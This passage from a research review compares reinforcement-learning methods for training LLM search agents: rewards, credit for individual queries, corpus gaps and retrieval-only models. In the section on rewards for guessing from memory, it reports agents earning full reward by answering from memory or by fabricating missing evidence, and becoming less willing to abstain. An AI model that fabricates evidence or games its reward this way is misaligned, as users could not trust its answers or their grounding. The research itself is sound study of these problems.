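Partial credit should make ties rarer. In *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.8-billion-parameter model three times with each of three rewards. The model averaged 27.1% EM with an EM reward and about 30.6% with either of two F1 rewards. They suspect that ties caused the difference but did not record how often ties occurred.

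*How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found that a 7B model scored 42.2% when trained with an exact-match (EM) reward and 39.1% with an F1 reward. The F1-trained model did worse because it increasingly stopped without giving an answer, which earns zero, the same as a wrong answer. Adding small penalties for skipping the search or the answer raised the F1 result to 42.9%.

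The choice of learning algorithm also affects how much an agent searches. Jin and colleagues mostly used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which trains a second model to predict the reward instead of comparing attempts within a group. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, the PPO agent made almost two searches per question on benchmarks whose questions need only one fact. An agent trained with REINFORCE, an older and simpler algorithm, made about one search per question, and both agents scored 52.0%.

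### A controlled comparison of four methods

Published search agents differ in their questions, corpora and code, so their scores say little about which training method is best. Zhao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval, Reward, and Training Protocols*, compared four methods under shared conditions. They trained every model on the same 9,000 questions from HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, with the same code, groups of eight attempts and at most four rounds of search. The 4,125 test questions came from those three datasets and two others, Bamboogle and PopQA. All four methods build on GRPO:

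- Search-R1 rewards only the final answer.
- GiGPO also compares individual steps from different attempts that had reached a similar point.
- IGPO also rewards each search for raising the probability that the model assigns to the correct answer.
- Tree-GRPO starts new attempts from the middle of earlier ones and compares the branches.

The table shows average EM in per cent. "Native" is the format for calling a search tool that the models' developers had already trained them to use, and "tags" is the simpler markup from Search-R1.

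| Model and tool format | Search-R1 | GiGPO | IGPO | Tree-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 8B, native | 49.5 | 47.2 | 49.1 | 44.6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, native | 45.2 | 44.6 | 33.8 | 41.8 |
| Qwen3 8B, tags | 42.4 | 45.4 | 42.9 | 44.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct, tags | 39.6 | 41.2 | 38.1 | 41.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B Base, tags | 45.5 | 43.5 | 29.7 | 40.5 |

The simplest method had the best average in three of the five settings, but by only 0.4, 0.6 and 2.0 points. It trailed the best method by 3.0 and 1.7 points in the other two. Averaged over the five settings, Search-R1 and GiGPO are tied at 44.4%. Jayadas and colleagues' runs with an EM reward differed by up to 5 points when only the random seed changed, though with a much smaller model, so a lead of less than a point means little. Still, the more elaborate methods were not reliably better in these settings. IGPO was much worse on some models,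 perhaps because a weaker model's probabilities don't reliably indicate whether a search helped.

Other choices affected scores as much as the method did. Switching from tags to the native format raised Search-R1's score by 7 points on Qwen3 8B. Raising the limit on search rounds from 4 to 32, in both training and testing, lowered the scores of three of the methods by 4 to 6 points. Collecting attempts on 512 questions instead of 32 before updating the model lowered Search-R1's score by 6 points, probably because later updates then used attempts from an outdated version of the model.

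### Whether the trained models write better queries

Zhao and colleagues also tested the queries separately from the answers. They ran the trained Qwen3 8B models on 2,000 new questions with annotated evidence. For each search in a run, they gave the untrained model the same question and search history and asked it to write the next query. They then compared what its query retrieved with what the trained model's query retrieved.

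The table gives the recall of single queries as a percentage. Overlap is the percentage of a query's results that earlier searches had already returned.

| Method | Searches per question | Recall, trained | Recall, untrained | Overlap, trained | Overlap, untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 2.00 | 37.2 | 41.7 | 4.2 | 7.9 |
| GiGPO | 1.67 | 49.6 | 40.0 | 10.5 | 7.6 |
| IGPO | 3.00 | 43.1 | 43.6 | 40.2 | 36.0 |
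| Tree-GRPO | 2.05 | 39.8 | 42.6 | 26.5 | 8.7 |

Recall fell in three of the four methods, though IGPO's drop of half a point is too small to mean much. GiGPO's recall rose by almost 10 points. Zhao and colleagues think this is because GiGPO gives more credit to steps near the end of an attempt. This favours short attempts, in which each query has to find more. IGPO rewards every search that makes the correct answer more likely, which may encourage unnecessary searches.

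An agent's answers can improve even if its individual queries get worse. An agent that searches twice, with a recall of 37% each time and no overlap in what it finds, gets 74% of the evidence, which is more than it would get from one search with a recall of 42%. Training can also make a model better at reading passages, finishing within the limits and formatting its answer as expected. The gain that Jin and colleagues measured without any search shows how much EM can rise for such reasons.

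Search-R1's lower overlap, which Zhao and colleagues read as a sign of more varied searching, only partly offsets its lower recall. If gold documents repeat as often as other results, each of its queries still found slightly less new evidence than the untrained model's (about 36% against 38%).

An important limitation of the test is that the untrained model never had to search on its own. It wrote each query from a history that the trained model had built up, so it benefited from any good searches in that history. It also didn't have to decide whether to continue, and being explicitly asked for a query may have helped it. On its own, it might have started badly or stopped too early, so the test can't show which model would have found more evidence over a whole run. LeReT's gains in recall, by contrast, come from comparing complete runs.

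Like LeReT's reward, the test also gives no credit to a query that finds no gold document but makes the next search easier.

### Rewards for guessing from memory

Many of these experiments use the same 2018 copy of Wikipedia as their corpus, and it is incomplete. Zhao and colleagues checked it for every gold document from the three datasets they trained on and found 295,331 missing. As a result, 3,321 of their 9,000 training questions had gold evidence that no query could retrieve.

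This does harm mainly when the model gets one of those questions right on some of its eight attempts and wrong on others, since a group with equal scores doesn't change the model. During Search-R1 training, the model answered 1,697 of those questions correctly at least once. It was right all eight times on 831 of them, so those groups had no effect. The other 866, almost 10% of the training set, had mixed scores and changed the model. The other three methods had between 698 and 890 such groups.

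Many of these correct answers were probably guesses from memory. The prompt told the model to base its answer strictly on the retrieved information, but the reward did not depend on whether it did. Other explanations will account for some cases. A fact can appear in a passage that annotators did not mark, and a model that guesses at random on a yes-or-no question will almost certainly be right at least once in eight attempts, though rarely all eight times.

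*SOAR* (2026) describes a more worrying version of the same problem, in which Search-R1 sometimes failed to retrieve a key piece of evidence, made it up, and still reached the correct answer. During training, such an attempt would earn the full reward, so the model may learn to fabricate missing steps. *EchoSpec* (2026) reports that Search-R1 training also makes a model abstain less often when the evidence is missing.

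Zhao and colleagues added the missing documents to the corpus and retrained all the models. They also trained models on only the questions whose evidence was in the original corpus, once with that corpus and once with the repaired one. The table shows average EM for Qwen3 8B, always tested with the repaired corpus. The ranges in the middle column give the results for the two training corpora.

| Method | All questions, faulty corpus | Answerable questions only | All questions, repaired corpus |
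|---|---|---|---|
| Search-R1 | 43.7 | 45.8–46.1 | 49.5 |
| GiGPO | 44.1 | 45.8–46.0 | 47.2 |
| IGPO | 43.7 | 46.8–47.9 | 49.1 |
| Tree-GRPO | 42.6 | 44.0–44.9 | 44.6 |

Training on the repaired corpus raised scores by 2 to 6 points. Dropping the unanswerable questions raised scores by 1 to 4 points, even though it removed more than a third of the training data, which is good evidence that training on those questions was harmful. Keeping the questions and restoring the evidence needed to answer them added another 1 to 4 points for every method except Tree-GRPO.

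Zhao and colleagues conclude that the corpus matters more than the training algorithm. This is clearly true of models trained on the faulty corpus, where the best and worst methods were only 1.5 points apart. On the repaired corpus the gap grew to 4.9 points, about as large as the gain from the repair, so the fault had also hidden differences between the methods.

Guessing works much less often on harder questions. *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026) compares several agents on questions that take many searches. On 366 of these questions, some agents retrieved gold evidence and others did not. Agents that retrieved it were right 73.8% of the time, and the others 2.2%. Training on such questions would seldom reward a guess, but a model that isn't already good at them would fail most attempts, so many groups would contain only zero rewards.

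### Whether other studies agree

Several studies find greater harm from rewarding only the answer. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trained a 3B agent on EM alone and found that in 23.4% of its attempts it never searched, repeated a query or issued an invalid one. Those attempts ended in a correct answer 19.8% of the time, compared with 52.0% for the rest. Harder questions may explain part of this gap, because an agent that is stuck is more likely to repeat itself. But when Wang and colleagues trained the agent first to retrieve text containing the answer and then on EM, the share of flawed attempts fell to 7.0%.

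*SmartSearch* (2026) reports that agents trained only on outcomes often score about 5 points below agents also rewarded for intermediate steps. In a more closely matched comparison, Huang and colleagues gained 3.1 points of F1 by also crediting each search for the evidence it found. They built their training questions from passages in their own corpus, which should largely have avoided the fault that Zhao and colleagues discovered. But Huang and colleagues compared two trained models, so their result does not show whether outcome training made the queries worse than the untrained model's.

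Other results favour the simple reward. According to Huang and colleagues, *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) found only limited gains from rewarding retrieval. Coelho and colleagues' 1.7B agent, whose reinforcement learning used only an outcome reward, averaged 66.0% on seven benchmarks, compared with 65.3% for the 3B SmartSearch agent. But the 1.7B agent had first learned to imitate 6,300 successful attempts by GPT-4.1 mini, so it already had some practice at searching.

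These findings conflict less than they seem to, because none of the four methods that Zhao and colleagues compared checks whether a search returned the annotated evidence. GiGPO and Tree-GRPO pass the final answer's score back to individual steps. IGPO measures how likely the model is to give the correct answer, which the model can also know from memory. The comparison is therefore evidence against these ways of assigning credit to steps, but it doesn't test whether rewarding the retrieved documents themselves would work better.

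## Crediting each search for the evidence it finds

An outcome reward gives two failed attempts at the *Armada* question the same score of zero, even if one retrieved the article on the novel and the other found only articles about the Spanish fleet. It also gives every query within an attempt the same credit.

Several groups have tried to fix this by scoring each search on what it retrieved. Their results conflict and seem to depend on what counts as evidence and which words get the credit. In the most detailed experiment, the trained agent found more evidence but was probably no better at using it.

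### Judging a query by the answer it leads to

Hsu and colleagues ran LeReT on HotpotQA with two rewards. One was the usual average precision of the documents. For the other, a language model answered the question from the documents, and the answer's F1 score was the query's reward. The table shows the recall of Llama 3 8B as a percentage.

| Reward used in training | After one search | After two searches |
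|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 44.2 | 55.5 |
| F1 of the answer | 49.6 | 56.8 |
| Average precision of the documents | 56.7 | 77.1 |

Training with the F1 reward achieved a fair part of the possible gain in the first search, but almost none over both searches combined. The trained model's second search added only 7 points of recall, compared with 11 for the untrained model.

The training pairs explain much of this. In 25% of the HotpotQA pairs, the query with the higher F1 had retrieved the worse documents, and in another 38% the documents were equally good. Hsu and colleagues count both kinds as wrong, which together make up well over half the data. That is a little harsh on the ties, which mostly add noise. But even without counting ties as wrong, the pairs from the second search were bad. The query with the higher F1 had the worse documents in 38% of them and the better documents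 in fewer than a quarter. In the first search, it had the better documents in 52% of pairs and the worse documents in 11%.

A model can answer correctly from memory after a useless search, or misread good documents, so the F1 score of its answer is an unreliable reward for the search. Short answers make this worse. Every HoVer answer and more than half of those in HotpotQA are a single word, so many queries get the same F1 and produce no preference pair. LeReT also drops any list of results that has received the maximum reward, so a lucky guess can end the search before it finds the gold documents. With the F1 reward, HoVer produced about 10,000 pairs instead of 88,000.

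This comparison was likely to favour the retrieval reward because recall is close to what average precision rewards, and Hsu and colleagues did not compare the two trained models' answers. LeReT also learns from a few queries collected in advance, whereas Search-R1 keeps generating new attempts, which gives chance results more opportunity to average out. The experiment therefore shows that an answer's F1 is a poor label for a single query, but not that outcome training fails.

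### A retrieval bonus that did not help

If the final answer is a noisy measure of how good the queries were, adding a reward for retrieval should help. Four of the Search-R1 developers tried this in *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*. They gave an attempt with a wrong answer an extra 0.1 if any retrieved passage contained the text of the correct answer. The table shows average exact match (EM) over seven benchmarks.

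| Model and algorithm | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| 3B, PPO | 38.9 | 34.0 |
| 3B, GRPO | 38.2 | 38.5 |
| 7B, PPO | 43.4 | 41.9 |
| 7B, GRPO | 42.0 | 41.0 |

Only one of the four scores rose, and only slightly. Larger bonuses lowered the scores further. The developers suggest that the outcome reward is enough, because a search that finds relevant text tends to lead to a correct answer anyway.

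The design of the bonus may be as much to blame. The bonus goes to the whole attempt, so when a useful query is followed by a wrong answer, it rewards both. It also ignores intermediate facts. A search that identifies Naratheinkha gets no bonus unless a passage names his dynasty, while a passage about temples could trigger the bonus by containing the words "Pagan dynasty" without mentioning his father. The result is good evidence against this bonus, but weak evidence against rewarding retrieval in general.

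### Scoring searches one at a time

Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *StepSearch*, gave each search its own reward:

reward = information gain − repetition

For each gold document, a program records the highest similarity any retrieved passage has reached so far, scored from 0 to 1 by shared words. A search's information gain is the average increase in these scores. Its repetition is the share of its results that earlier searches had already returned.

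Suppose the first search for the *Armada* question reaches a similarity of 0.8 to the article on the novel and 0.1 to the one on Ernest Cline, for a gain of (0.8 + 0.1)/2 = 0.45. The next search raises the similarity to the Cline article to 0.9, for a gain of (0 + 0.8)/2 = 0.40. But if one of its three passages is a repeat, a penalty of 0.33 reduces the reward to 0.07, even though the search found exactly what was missing.

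The method still worked fairly well. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on 19,000 MuSiQue questions. In addition to the per-search reward, they rewarded correct answers and queries that resembled reference queries. The 7B model's EM averaged 36.2% over four multi-step benchmarks, compared with 32.2% for PPO with only the answer's F1 as reward. Without the per-search reward, the score fell to 32.4%, so this reward accounts for most of the gain. The gain was much larger for the 3B model, from 17.9% to 29.4%.

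Part of StepSearch's gain at 3B may come from teaching a small model to use the search tool properly, which a much simpler reward can also do. In *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents*, the same 3B model averaged 17.4% on these four benchmarks after PPO training with a reward for answers alone. Adding a reward for following the required format, but none for retrieval, raised the average to 30.8%. The two papers used different training questions, so their numbers aren't strictly comparable.

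In *Erase to Improve*, the same group later kept the StepSearch reward, deleted any step that scored too low and let the model try again from that point (An, Wang and colleagues, 2026). This raised the 7B model's average to 41.2%. The program needs the gold documents to identify which steps to delete, so the method depends even more heavily on annotations.

*ABSeeker* (Lu, Ye and colleagues, 2026) does not need gold documents. It gives a language model the question and its correct answer, and has the model search the web for clues, which are facts that connect the two. The model then scores every step of an agent's attempts against these clues. Each step starts with 1 point, gains 0.8 for finding or confirming a clue, and loses 0.8 for wrongly dismissing one. Scores are kept between 0 and 2.

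The answer to one training question is the skincare brand CeraVe. In one attempt, the agent earned 1.8 points at step 22 for linking the clues to CeraVe, but 0.2 at step 56, when it abandoned CeraVe for a wrong candidate. Its final answer was wrong, so an outcome reward would have discouraged both steps equally.

Nearly 10% of the steps in failed attempts scored above 1, so outcome training discourages some useful work. A 4B agent trained on these scores reached 37.3% on BrowseComp, a benchmark of questions that need long web searches, compared with 33.5% for ordinary GRPO from the same starting point. It was also 2 to 5 points ahead on four other benchmarks. Because the scores cover reasoning and final answers as well as searches, the gain can't be attributed to better queries alone.

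### What counts as evidence, and which words get the credit

Huang and colleagues tested these two choices separately. They built 14,000 training questions by linking facts from Wikidata. For each subquestion, they recorded the passages that answer it and the earlier answers it depends on. They then compared three measures of progress:

- Evidence coverage is the share of subquestions whose supporting passages the searches have retrieved.
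- Coverage with dependencies counts a subquestion only when every subquestion it depends on also counts.
- Answer match is 1 once any retrieved passage contains the final answer, and 0 until then.

In a chain of subquestions A, B and C, each depends on the one before. If the first search retrieves the passages for A and C, evidence coverage is 2/3, but coverage with dependencies is only 1/3, because C doesn't count without B. This happened in the Burma run, where the agent found the monarch and the dynasty but not the father. If the next search finds B, evidence coverage rises by 1/3 and coverage with dependencies by 2/3, because C now counts as well. Both measures end at 1, but coverage with dependencies gives more of the credit to the second search. A search gets credit only for new progress, so it gets none for retrieving the same passages again.

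Huang and colleagues used each measure in two ways. In the whole-attempt version, they added a quarter of the final progress to the answer's F1 and ran GRPO as usual. In the per-query version, every word kept its ordinary advantage from the answer, and the words of each query received additional credit. They set this credit by comparing the query's gain with the other attempts' gains at the same point, so a below-average search received negative credit.

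The table shows an invented example in which the model attempts the Burma question five times. It searches once per attempt, and all five answers are wrong, with an F1 of 0. The numbers leave out a small adjustment for query length.

| Subquestions found | Outcome only, every word | Whole attempt, every word | Per query, query words only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 0 | +1.57 | +0.78 |
| 1 of 3 | 0 | +0.45 | +0.22 |
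| None (three attempts) | 0 | −0.67 | −0.34 |

Both versions let the model learn from a group that provides no signal in outcome training. But the whole-attempt version also reinforces the wrong answer from the attempt with the best searches, which is a problem for a system meant to avoid fabricated answers. Choosing a smaller share than a quarter would hardly help, because GRPO rescales the differences when all the answers score the same. Per-query credit makes the good query more likely without reinforcing the wrong answer.

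Outcome-only training gave an average F1 of 51.25 over seven benchmarks. The table shows the results with each form of retrieval credit.

| Measure of progress | Whole attempt | Per query |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence coverage | 52.64 | 54.34 |
| Coverage with dependencies | 52.82 | 52.96 |
| Answer match | 52.66 | 53.51 |

All six versions beat outcome-only training, and per-query credit was better for every measure. The best version, which credited each query for its evidence coverage, gained 3.09 points overall, 4.81 on multi-step questions and 1.23 on single-fact questions.

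To test whether credit must reach the right query, Huang and colleagues shuffled it among searches made at the same point in different attempts. The total credit stayed the same, but a good query might receive a bad query's score. F1 fell from 54.34 to 52.22, which removed about two thirds of the gain. With answer match, shuffling lowered the result to 50.39, below outcome-only training. This is the best evidence that the benefit comes from learning which queries worked, and not just from a stronger training signal. Some of the remaining gain may be due to chance, since a random shuffle leaves some credit in place.

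Most of the benefit came from groups whose answers had different scores, unlike the group in the invented example. When Huang and colleagues gave per-query coverage credit only in groups with tied scores, F1 was 52.07. When they gave it only in the other groups, F1 was 54.02, nearly the full result. This may be because attempts with tied scores rarely differed in the evidence they found. In an earlier sample of training attempts, coverage with dependencies varied within only 63 of 332 tied groups. In most of the others, the attempts had presumably all found the same amount of evidence, often none. Crediting searches thus seems most useful for correcting the outcome reward when it reinforces the wrong searches, such as a useless query followed by a lucky guess.

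The smaller differences in the table may be noise. The two coverage measures differed at some point in only 4% of training attempts (310 of 7,680), yet the per-query results are 1.4 points apart. Such rare differences could compound during training, but a gap of this size could also arise between two runs of the same method. The main result is more reliable because the best version was ahead on all seven benchmarks, although Huang and colleagues had used those benchmarks to guide development.

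### More evidence, but no better use of it

F1 alone doesn't distinguish better searching from better answering, so Huang and colleagues ran the outcome-only agent and the best per-query agent on 1,200 further questions with annotated evidence.

| | Outcome only | Per-query coverage credit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean evidence coverage | 27.5% | 32.0% |
| Questions with no evidence found | 616 | 551 |
| Questions with some evidence found | 442 | 482 |
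| Questions with all evidence found | 142 | 167 |
| Searches per question | 2.45 | 2.55 |

Coverage rose by about a sixth while the number of searches rose by only 4%, so most of the improvement came from better queries. Each agent built its own search history over a complete run, so the comparison avoids the main weakness of Zhao and colleagues' test of single queries.

One example is the question about Robert Rosenstone's university, which describes him without naming him. The outcome-only agent sent three almost identical queries before it found Rosenstone and Caltech. The other agent found both with its first query, then searched for "Rosenstone" and "Caltech" together and retrieved the passage about his career there. Both answers were correct, but the second agent had more evidence for its answer. This example is a favourable one. There were only three cases with several pieces of evidence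 where the second agent found them all, with fewer searches, and the outcome-only agent missed at least one.

Huang and colleagues also grouped the questions by how much evidence each agent had found and compared the F1 of the answers. Both agents scored higher when they had found more evidence, but neither was consistently ahead when they had found the same amount. The new agent seems to answer better because it finds the evidence more often, rather than because it uses the evidence better. This is roughly what one would expect, since the method adds credit only to the words of queries.

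The comparison can't prove this, because the groups contain different questions for each agent. If the new agent found complete evidence for some harder questions, an equal F1 could hide some improvement in how it used the evidence. The gain in coverage may also come partly from learning to find the particular passages that the two sets share, since 507 of the 1,200 questions have at least some annotated evidence in common with the training questions.

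Even taken at face value, the gain would do little to reduce fabricated answers. Complete coverage rose from 11.8% to 13.9% of the questions. If complete coverage means sufficient evidence, and the agent fabricates 10% of the time with sufficient evidence and 50% of the time without it, as in the earlier invented example, the overall fabrication rate would fall from 45.3% to 44.4%. The real effect could be larger, because some questions can be answered with incomplete coverage, as the Rosenstone case shows. But the agent still has only partial evidence or none for most of the questions, and crediting its queries doesn't teach it when to abstain.

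### Why the studies disagree

Zhao and colleagues tested three methods of crediting steps, and none reliably outperformed the plain outcome reward. Unlike Huang and colleagues, they didn't use annotated evidence to assign credit. That difference probably matters, but it can't be the whole explanation, because answer match needs no annotated passages and still gained 2.3 points when each query received its own credit.

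Answer match at least depends on the text a search returned, whereas the signals in Zhao and colleagues' comparison can also reward a lucky guess or an answer from memory.

The rewards also create different incentives to keep searching. According to Zhao and colleagues, IGPO's rewards for individual searches dominate training when the answer is wrong, which favours more searching. In Huang and colleagues' per-query version, the credits at each point average about zero across the attempts, so an extra search has no built-in reward. This fits the small rise in the number of searches.

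Missing documents are an unlikely explanation, since Zhao and colleagues' main comparison used the repaired corpus and Huang and colleagues built their questions from passages in their own corpus. But the questions differed. About 59% of Huang and colleagues' training questions belong to their three- and four-hop categories, while many of the questions in Zhao and colleagues' mix need only two facts. A longer chain leaves more partial progress to reward. Model size may also matter. Huang and colleagues tested only a 4B model, while Zhao and colleagues used 7B and 8B models, and StepSearch gained much less at 7B than at 3B.

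Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Supervising the search process produces reliable and generalizable information-seeking agents*, favor crediting individual searches. Their agent, trained this way, retrieved more of the gold documents than Search-R1 and another agent trained only on outcomes. But their agent also checks its draft reasoning for unsupported claims before each query, and a separate model chooses the best of several possible actions. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the training signal.

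Rewarding a query for the evidence it retrieves probably improves searching, at least in small models and when the credit goes to the right query. The size of the benefit is much less certain, because a gain of 3 points from what seems to be one training run per method is not far above what chance can produce. A better test would add Huang and colleagues' per-query credit to Zhao and colleagues' setup, repeat the training several times, and measure recall over complete runs.

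## Developers' reports on models built only to search

Several newer systems use one model to search and return a list of documents, usually ranked, and a second model to write the answer from them. LeReT also trained only the search model, but it passed on everything the searches returned, while the newer search models choose when to stop and which documents to pass on.

With this division of work, developers can pair a small searcher with a large model whose weights they can't change, and the large model doesn't have to read the results of every failed search. Nearly all the evidence comes from the developers themselves, some of whom sell the product. They report large gains in retrieval, but none of them measured whether the documents supported the answers.

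### Rewarding documents for the answers they lead to

Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *s3*, trained a 7B searcher. It begins with the results for the user's own question. In each round it writes a query, selects up to three useful documents and decides whether to continue. A frozen generator, Qwen2.5 14B, then answers from the selection. The reward is called Gain Beyond RAG:

GBR = Acc(G(Q, D_s3)) − Acc(G(Q, D_RAG))

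G(Q, D) is the generator's answer to question Q from documents D. D_s3 is the set of documents the searcher selects, and D_RAG is the set a single search returns with the question itself as the query. Acc is 1 if the answer contains the reference answer and 0 if not.

In training, the second term was always 0, because Jiang and colleagues kept only questions that the generator got wrong with plain RAG. The reward was therefore just the accuracy of the new answer, and plain RAG mattered only for choosing the questions. This filter also helps by removing many of the questions on which a useless search could earn a reward, because when the generator can answer a question from memory, it will usually also get it right with plain RAG.

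Either GBR or recall can be high when the other is low. If the searcher finds both gold documents for the *Armada* question and the generator misreads them, recall is 100% and GBR is 0. If the searcher finds only a news report that annotators never marked as gold, about the film, recall is 0 and GBR may be 1. GBR can be computed without gold documents, but it doesn't measure partial progress, and it depends on how well one particular generator uses the text.

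The table shows average accuracy in per cent over six question sets, with three generators that the training left unchanged.

| Source of the documents | Qwen2.5 7B | Qwen2.5 14B | Claude 3 Haiku |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (step-by-step reasoning from memory) | 32.3 | 35.0 | 50.3 |
| One search with the question | 48.5 | 50.6 | 51.1 |
| Search-R1 7B | 54.0 | 56.4 | 57.8 |
| s3 | 56.1 | 57.6 | 58.9 |

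The s3 searcher beat plain RAG by 7 to 8 points after training on about 2,400 questions, compared with 170,000 for Search-R1. Its documents were only 1 to 2 points better than Search-R1's, and on MuSiQue, which has the longest chains, they were 3 to 4 points worse with every generator. Claude 3 Haiku did almost as well without documents as with plain RAG, so many of its correct answers may depend little on the documents.

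Jiang and colleagues' results don't really support their argument that recall is a poor training target because it is disconnected from the answer. DeepRetrieval, an earlier system trained on retrieval scores, raised Claude 3 Haiku's accuracy by 8.2 points over plain RAG with the same keyword retriever. Their own system, s3, raised it by 7.8 points over plain RAG with an embedding retriever.

### Rewarding the documents themselves

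Later search models were again rewarded for finding gold documents. Rumpf and Dauncey (2026) describe their company's model, SID-1, in *Training SID-1 to beat GPT-5 at search with 1k+ QPS RL*, published on the blog of the firm that supplies its search database. They trained SID-1 with a version of GRPO on questions about finance, science, law, email and general knowledge. The reward depended on whether an attempt found the gold documents, ranked them correctly and finished quickly. Because faster attempts earned more reward, SID-1 learned to send many queries at once. The number of searches per question grew from about 5 to 20, while the number of rounds stayed at three or four. Queries sent together can't build on each other's results, so a question that needs a chain of searches, like the Burma question, still takes several rounds.

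Chroma (2026), another search database company, built Context-1 from OpenAI's open 20B model, gpt-oss-20b. The main part of its reward combines recall R with precision P, the share of returned documents that are relevant:

F_β = (1 + β²) × P × R / (β² × P + R)

During training, the weight on recall was reduced from 16 times that of precision (β = 4) to four times (β = 2). For a question with four gold documents, a list of 20 documents that includes all four has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.2, so it scores 0.81 at β = 4 but 0.56 at β = 2. A list of four documents, three of them gold, scores 0.75 at either setting. The longer list therefore scores higher only early in training, which encourages the model to search widely at first and be more selective later.

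Context-1 also earns credit for every gold document that appeared in its search results, including those it later discarded. Chroma says that without this credit, the agent can settle into making one or two broad searches and stopping. The model gets a further 1-point bonus for returning a passage that contains the answer.

*Harness-1* (Jiang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) started from the same 20B model and used a similar reward with β = 2. Its developers include people who worked on s3 and Context-1, so it isn't an independent test of either. A run can earn up to 3.35 points, of which 2.2 depend on documents containing the final answer. The reward also includes a small bonus for using a variety of tools. In a training run without this bonus, the agent did little but search, and the share of gold documents it returned levelled off at about 53% instead of 60%.

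### Deciding what to keep

A search agent's input fills up quickly, and irrelevant passages can distract it. Context-1 therefore deletes passages while it searches. In Chroma's tests, its input was limited to about 24,000 tokens (words or word fragments). After each step, the program running the agent reports how much room is left, and once the input is nearly full, the agent can only delete passages or finish. The program also makes later searches skip passages the agent has already seen, so the agent can't recover a passage it deleted by mistake by searching again.

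Training improved this selection more than it improved the searching. The untrained model found 64.0% of the gold documents and returned 36.1%, or 56% of those it had found. Context-1 found 73.9% and returned 64.1%, or 87% of those it had found. Better selection accounts for roughly 19 points of the 28-point gain in gold documents returned, and better searching for the other 9.

Harness-1 leaves more of the record-keeping to the surrounding program, or harness. The program stores the full text of every passage but shows the model only the four sentences that best match the query. It also lists names and dates that appear in several documents, and starts a shortlist with the top eight results of the first successful search. The model edits the shortlist, which can hold up to 30 documents, and labels each document by importance. When Jiang and colleagues switched all these aids off without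 retraining the model, recall fell by about an eighth on 100 questions from BrowseComp-Plus, which pairs hard, many-sided questions with a fixed collection of about 100,000 web documents.

### Recall against frontier models and single searches

Jiang and colleagues tested the search models on eight benchmarks covering web pages, company filings, patents and multi-step questions. The table shows the average percentage of gold documents that each model came across and the average percentage it finally returned.

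| Searcher | Came across | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b, untrained for search | 59 | 26 |
| Context-1 | 76 | 60 |
| Harness-1 | 81 | 73 |
| GPT-5.4 | 75 | 71 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 73 | 69 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79 | 76 |

Harness-1's 73.0% is impressive for a model of its size, and it did well on the four benchmarks not used in its training. But its lead over GPT-5.4 may come from the harness, because the frontier models ran in Context-1's harness while Harness-1 ran in its own. Jiang and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 in both harnesses on three of the benchmarks. Its recall was 80.7% in Context-1's and 84.9% in Harness-1's, a larger difference than the 2-point lead in the table.

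The tight token budget also lowered some frontier models' scores in Chroma's own tests, which covered web pages, filings, patents, emails and several public benchmarks. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5.2's score rose from 82% to 94% when it had 200,000 tokens and no deletion tool. These scores are apparently the share of questions for which a returned document contained the answer. Averaged over the nine test sets, Context-1 scored 78%, GPT-5.4 86% and Claude Opus 4.6 89%. Merging the results of four Context-1 runs raised its score to 88%, and Chroma reports that the four runs still cost less than one run of a larger model.

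Neither report gives the recall of a single search. Rumpf and Dauncey report that SID-1 has nearly twice the recall of conventional pipelines. Machine Learning at Scale's *Your RAG stack has about a year left*, a newsletter article, repeats the company's recall figures: 84% for SID-1, 78% for GPT-5.1 and 45% for an embedding search whose results a second model reorders. The 84% is probably for a version that merges four runs, because in Rumpf and Dauncey's chart only a version labelled "4x" is clearly ahead of GPT-5.1, and the ordinary version is about level with it.

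T-Tech's *T-Search* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a newer open model trained on recall alone. With three runs merged, its top ten results contained 61.3% of the gold evidence on average, 19.8 points more than its base model's. The benchmarks and measures differ too much to rank this model against the others.

### Training the searcher and the answerer together

*KARL* (2026), from the data company Databricks, instead uses one model to search, summarise its own history when the input gets too long, and write the answer. The answer's score is the only reward for all three tasks. For long answers, the score is based on how many of the reference answer's facts appear in the model's answer.

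Databricks trained the open model GLM 4.5 Air on synthetic questions about web documents and biomedical abstracts. It tested the model on those two collections plus financial reports, Wikipedia, software documentation and internal company notes. The model's average answer score rose from 52.6 to 58.9, compared with 67.5 for Claude Opus 4.6. Combining ten parallel runs brought it level with Opus.

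Databricks used a version trained only for BrowseComp-Plus to test the skills separately. One model searched and answered while another wrote the summaries, and Databricks tried the untrained and trained models in each role. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

| Searching and answering | Untrained summariser | Trained summariser |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 44 | 54 |
| Trained | 46 | 57 |

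The trained summariser added 10 or 11 points, while training the model that searched and answered added only 2 or 3. As with Context-1, most of the gain came from keeping evidence, and better queries can explain only a small part of it.

The same version retrieved 68.1% of the gold documents and answered 57.0% of the questions correctly. With a different retriever, recall rose to 69.8% and accuracy was practically unchanged at 56.8%. Small differences in recall between searchers may therefore have little effect on answer accuracy. Databricks has also built a model for retrieval alone, Instructed-Retriever-1, which writes queries and reorders the results.

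### What recall leaves open about grounding

Higher recall makes more supported answers possible, but whether the answering model gives them is a separate question.

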